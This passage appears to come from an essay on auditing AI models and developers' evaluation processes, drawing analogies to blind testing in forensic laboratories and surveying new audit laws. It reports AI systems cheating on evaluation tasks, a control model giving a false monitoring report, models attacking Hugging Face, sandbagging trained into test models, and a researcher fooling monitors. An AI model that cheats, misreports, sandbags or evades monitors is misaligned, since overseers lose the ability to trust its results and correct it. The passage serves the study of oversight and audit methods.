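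Both controls misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, and one gave a clearly false and misleading report when asked to monitor another system. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have caught every saboteur if the controls had behaved as well as a released model. Whether an auditor passes can therefore depend on the choice of controls.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a similar problem in audits where AI systems check scientific results and data for errors. The researchers read every warning about a supposedly clean item and found that the auditor had caught real defects that they themselves had introduced by accident. A false-positive rate calculated without that check would have partly measured the researchers' own mistakes. Houston's quality staff had the same experience with their contaminated cocaine sample.

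### Whether the rates carry over to ordinary models

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it with brief training on one subject, and earlier work cited in AuditBench found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. In the hidden-objectives study, the training material described the invented biases, and three of the teams had a sample of that material. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training would probably have no document describing it.

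A flaw that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their organisers trained sandbagging directly into the models and chose the tests to defeat the auditors. A model that came to sandbag without such training might spell out its strategy in its reasoning, where an auditor could read it, or it might adapt to whatever the auditor tried. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in AuditBench suggests that how a flaw arises could matter more than the choice of auditing tool.

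A technique that works on one model may not work on a second model with the same flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the hidden objective in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. The original model had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's messages, and in 11.4% when made to continue a third-person description. Both rates were close to zero in the copy. With 100 samples per technique, the first drop could be chance, because a technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The second drop is far too large to be chance.

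Auditors in these games know they are being tested and that at least one model probably has a flaw. This gives them good reason to keep looking when an ordinary auditor might stop, so the games may overstate how often a routine audit would find a flaw. A developer could check this by occasionally including a model with a planted flaw among those due for routine audit, without telling the auditors, as Houston does with drug samples.

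An auditor's warning, like a laboratory's positive result, is also less likely to be right when flaws are rare. If an auditor flags 90% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, 75% of its warnings are right in a trial where two in five models are flawed. If only one in 50 ordinary models has such a flaw, about 8% of its warnings about them are right.

The model under audit may answer differently if it can tell that it is being audited. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily Petri's conversations could be told apart from real use. On its scale, where higher scores mean more realistic audits, conversations designed to reveal cheating on coding tasks scored 4.6%. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the score to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly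 reassuring, but a model that conceals a flaw could respond differently.

Automated auditors have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic says its agents found several notable behaviours in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language. Like the Dutch log of DNA errors, such a list includes only what somebody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

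Two auditors working separately on the same ordinary model could give a rough estimate of how many faults both had missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor has found half of the first one's faults. If the second auditor also found half of all the faults, the model has about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both auditors find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, which is likely when both are AI agents built on the same underlying model.

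## Audits of AI developers' evaluation processes

Before an AI developer releases a model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. It then uses the results to decide which safeguards to add. The developer's evaluation process consists of the tasks, software, prompting, scoring and review that produce these results. New laws and pledges will let outsiders audit parts of this process. An auditor might examine whether the developer followed its stated framework, whether its methods are sound, or whether its results are correct. Under most of the new rules, auditors will mainly check whether the developer followed its framework.

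### What the rules require auditors to conclude

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

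The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to report every year, from January 2028, whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor must also explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe how the audit was done. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

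Each developer writes its own framework, so the audits confirm compliance with the company's own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of biology tasks. An auditor can check that staff ran the tasks and acted on the score, but the law does not clearly require her to ask whether the tasks measure the dangerous ability.

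An auditor might get further in two ways. First, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which could include the draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations that NIST published in January 2026. That guidance is voluntary, but if a developer promises to follow it, an auditor can check whether it did. Second, the same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether a published test result was misleading. However, the ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly relied on a faulty test would probably be protected, even if the result was wrong.

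California has regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must report whether the developer followed its internal safety standards and list anything they could not assess. They must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their own protocols. A firm that advertised its skill at finding hidden flaws would therefore need some evidence, which might encourage more trials in which researchers plant a flaw for auditors to find.

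A companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to method validation. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly document, would also have counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as an audit. The enacted definition of an audit mentions only internal controls, processes and systems.

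The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to valid and reproducible tests and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators. Neither text requires an outsider to run cases with known answers through the developer's process.

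In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the president called the approach "self-policing". Under the accord, an independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

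Those three words could mean two different things. If a company runs a monitor to catch models that try to hack other systems, an auditor could confirm that the monitor was switched on and that staff read its alerts. Or she could stage hacking attempts and count how many the monitor caught. Either check would fit the wording, but only the second would yield an error rate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

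Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Working there could let them examine methods and results, but it does not determine what they will be asked to conclude.

| Rule or pledge | Following a stated framework | Soundness of method | Correctness of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Main question | Where the framework adopts a standard | Only if a statement was materially misleading |
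| California AB 1405 | Main question | Auditors must justify claims about their own protocols | Not required |
| California SB 813 | No duty on developers | The state considers the verifiers' methods | Not required |
| EU rules | Partly | Main question | No trial with known answers required |
| White House accord | Yes, for internal controls | Up to the company and its auditor | Possible for monitors and other controls |
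| Embedded evaluators | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or over 270 hours

Even an outsider who runs her own tests may be unable to say what the right result is. METR (2026) evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and tried to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a person would need, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. But METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and had to decide how to score those attempts. R&D World reports the results:

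| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person about 40 hours. It solves 6 without cheating, fails 6 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts the cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. The time horizon is therefore below 40 hours under the first rule, about 40 under the second and above 40 under the third, although the model's behaviour is the same.

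Discarding the awkward attempts removed the data for several of Sol's long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The interval around 71 hours ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five working years. The figure above 270 hours is also outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that gives a wildly different weight when someone puts on boots.

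METR's standard rule suits a customer who wants to know how much work the model will complete without cheating. It's less suitable for a safety decision, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have fallen below that threshold under the standard rule and above it under the other two. An auditor who checked only whether the testers had followed their standard rule would have approved the 11.3-hour estimate.

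### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access let METR run its own tasks and look for cheating in the model's reasoning.

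The list does not include OpenAI's own test tasks or scoring records, so METR was making a separate measurement rather than checking whether OpenAI had measured correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol does not reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's three time horizons do not show whether that conclusion was right, because they measure something else.

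OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information. The post still reported the record rate of cheating, but readers cannot tell whether METR would have written anything differently if it had not needed approval. An assessor's report on a forensic laboratory would have much the same credibility problem if the laboratory had the right to approve it.

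According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has also reviewed companies' risk assessments, including one by Anthropic on the risks from automated research and development. A reviewer of such a document can assess its method by asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but she would have to see or repeat the underlying tests to find out whether the reported results were correct.

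Investigations can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used about $400,000 in computing credits. That is about 13 times what Houston's laboratory spent on supplies for its hidden test cases in 2018. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The article gives no evidence that this distorted the findings, but models from the same family might miss the same problems. An auditor with an independent budget could have used another company's model as a check.

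### Why a developer is harder to test than a laboratory

A toxicology laboratory issues thousands of results a year by much the same method. A developer may release only a few models, and although each release comes with several verdicts, these are not independent. OpenAI released Sol with two smaller models and judged each in three areas of risk, giving nine verdicts. If the company used similar tasks and prompting for all three models, a single fault could have made several of those verdicts unreliable.

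The methods also change from one model to the next. Sol's results partly exceeded the range of a set of tasks that had worked for weaker models. Developers have to write harder tasks and adapt their software, so last year's error rate may not apply to this year's process. A laboratory that replaces an instrument also has to validate the new one, but it can use blood samples of known alcohol content. A developer that needs a harder test for a new ability may have no model known to have that ability.

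Some safety claims can't be checked against cases with known answers. OpenAI's system card, for example, describes safeguards intended to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of the three models. An auditor can prepare dangerous requests and count how often a safeguard blocks them, but she can't prepare a test case for whether the remaining risk is small enough, because that depends on what people will do with the model and how much risk is acceptable. A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that it is, since the events the developer is trying to rule out would be rare even if its safeguards were poor.

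Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Hiding the test from the developer's staff does not solve this, and reading the model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning mentions that this might be a test.

### Sending hidden cases through a developer's process

An outsider could still adapt Houston's programme to test some of a developer's verdicts. For example, if the developer classifies each model as above or below a threshold for hacking ability, the outsider would need models whose true classification she already knows.

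An auditor can make a test model that is above the threshold by taking a capable model and training it to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password. For example, the threshold might be 50% of the tasks, and the model might solve 70% with the password. The auditor then gives the model to the developer without mentioning the password. The model still has the ability, so if the developer reports that it is below the threshold, that is a false negative. This tests elicitation, which is the prompting, training and other work needed to bring out a model's full ability.

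It's harder to make a model known to be below the threshold, since testers may have failed to find its ability. An older model that performs far below 50% under every kind of testing is a safe choice, but it is also easy to classify. The false-positive rate would therefore be estimated from easier cases than the false-negative rate, and the outsider should report this.

Before submitting anything, the outsider and the developer would have to agree in writing on the scoring rule. It should cover attempts to cheat, inconclusive verdicts and precautionary ones. OpenAI's system card, for example, says the company is "treating" its three models as High in two areas, which is a decision about safeguards and not necessarily a finding about ability. If a developer treats a weak model as dangerous out of caution, the outsider could count this as a false positive or as a separate kind of answer. A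 table with a column for each possible verdict would let readers count it either way.

The hidden models would then enter the ordinary queue under plausible names. At least one or two people at the company would have to know about them, because someone must provide computing time and make sure nobody releases a test model by mistake. The evaluation staff would run their usual tests and issue a verdict, and the outsider would compare it with the answer she had recorded. She would also ask staff to report any model they suspected of being a test, because an evaluator who examines new models every day might easily notice one that is oddly bad at hacking.

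Suppose she submits ten models in a year, six above the threshold and four below it, and the developer classifies all ten correctly. By the earlier formula for a record with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the developer's error rate is 26%. For the dangerous error, calling a model above the threshold safe, only the six models above it count, and the bound is 39%. For false alarms, only the four models below it count, and the bound is 53%. An upper bound below 1% requires 299 cases without an error, which would take 30 years at ten models a year, and the process would have changed completely by then.

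These bounds also apply only to models like the ones she made, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

### Components that an outsider can test often

Parts of the process handle far more cases than the process as a whole. The scoring program, for example, may score thousands of attempts for every model. An outsider could mix these with attempts that she knows to be honest successes, failures or cheating. The numbers of cases below are guesses at what might be practical in a year.

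| What the outsider tests | Hidden case | Cases a year | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | Model of known ability | 10 | 26% |
| Elicitation | Locked model and a set of tasks | 30 | 9.5% |
| Human review | Result with a planted mistake | 100 | 3.0% |
| Cheating detector | Attempt known to contain cheating | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Scoring program | Attempt with a known outcome | 3,000 | 0.1% |

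As with Houston's bullets, the cases have to be reasonably independent, so the outsider should use many tasks with a few attempts at each.

The components that can be tested most often are not necessarily the most likely to cause a wrong verdict. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks and the threshold is still 50%. If the scoring program wrongly fails 1% of the model's successes, the score drops to 59.4% and the verdict is unchanged. If poor prompting loses a quarter of the model's successes, the score drops to 45% and the developer wrongly reports that the model is below the threshold, even if the scoring program makes almost no errors.

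The outsider can sometimes combine results for several components, because the chance of a wrong verdict is at most the sum of the chances that each component spoils it. Suppose that only elicitation and human review could spoil a verdict, and that both had the clean records in the table. The combined upper bound would be 9.5% + 3.0%, or 12.5%, less than half of the 26% from ten whole verdicts, though it would hold with at least 90% confidence, not 95%. But the calculation leaves out any fault that nobody thought to list. If someone tested the wrong version of a model, the equivalent of a swapped label, every component could work perfectly and the verdict could still be wrong. The outsider needs some whole-process cases to catch such faults.

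METR has already tried something similar on one component, monitoring. One of its researchers, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR said that monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. One person's attempt can show that a monitor has weaknesses, but measuring how often it misses misbehaviour would take many staged attempts of different kinds.

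Elicitation, cheating detection and scoring are therefore the most promising places to start. An outsider can know the right answers and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes its software. There will be too few verdicts about whole models to estimate a useful error rate, unless several developers use similar processes and pool their results. More cases would not help with claims about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because nobody knows the right answers.

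### What an honest audit opinion could state

In early 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited review, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Readers could use the level to judge how thoroughly the auditor looked, but not how often the developer's evaluations are wrong. Auditors need to report that error rate separately in their opinion, with the number of cases it is based on.

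Here is what an auditor might write after a year of reviewing records and submitting hidden cases. The company and the results are invented.

> We reviewed how the company evaluated the four models it released this year. Staff had followed the published framework in 38 of the 40 evaluation records we drew at random. In the other two they had shortened the testing, for reasons we describe below. We also submitted ten models of known hacking ability without telling the evaluation staff. They correctly placed six above the company's threshold and four below it, and recognised one of the ten as a test. With so few cases, the company could still be missing up to 39% of able models like our six. We gave the company's cheating detector 1,000 attempts that we knew contained cheating, and it missed 30, or 3% (95% interval 2.0% to 4.3%). We did not test the company's evaluations of biological or chemical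 risk, and we did not have access to the models' weights. We cannot give an error rate for the company's conclusion that its safeguards are sufficient, and we express no opinion on whether its models are safe.

The first paragraph is close to what Illinois requires, and the last states the kind of limitations that AB 1405 requires. No US law yet requires the two middle paragraphs, which are the only ones that cover wrong results. An auditor who submitted no hidden cases could still write the first and last paragraphs, but should add that she has no estimate of the error rate.

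A shorter opinion, such as "the company's evaluation process is reliable", would be easier to quote but as ambiguous as calling a laboratory reliable. The result of 38 out of 40 gives a 5% rate of departures in the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.6% to 17%, and a departure may or may not have changed a verdict.

### The case for auditing the process anyway

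An audit that cannot measure an error rate may still be worth having. Hidden cases show how well a process works when staff treat it as routine. But a company racing to release a valuable model may cut its tests short, which it has no reason to do for an obscure test model, so it might do well on hidden cases and still abandon the process for its most important releases. An auditor can find this out by reading the records of real releases.

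Audits also create a record. Illinois developers must keep each unredacted report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could later find out which tests the company ran and who approved the release. The auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Managers who expect these questions every year may be less willing to overrule the evaluation team quietly. The fines add less pressure, since the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

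The main danger is that a developer will write a vague framework because it is easier to follow. Suppose one company promises four weeks of expert testing and does three, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does one. An auditor would report a deviation at the first company and none at the second, even though the first tested its model three times as long. The number of deviations would be as misleading as a count of nonconformities at a crime laboratory. Auditors can reduce the problem by reporting what testing the developer did, and lawmakers could reduce it further by setting minimum testing requirements.

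New York's legislature passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but it was removed after months of negotiation that, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced. BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because it considered AI auditing immature. BSA has a point, because there is still little evidence on how often auditors find serious faults. This is a good reason to limit what auditors may claim, but a weaker reason to have no audits, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised does not require a mature science of evaluation.

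The wording of an auditor's opinion could eventually matter in court. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Jurors who hear only that a developer passed its audit could easily make the same mistake as jurors who hear that a crime laboratory is accredited. It would be better for them to hear the whole opinion, including how many hidden cases the auditor submitted, if any, and what she could not check.
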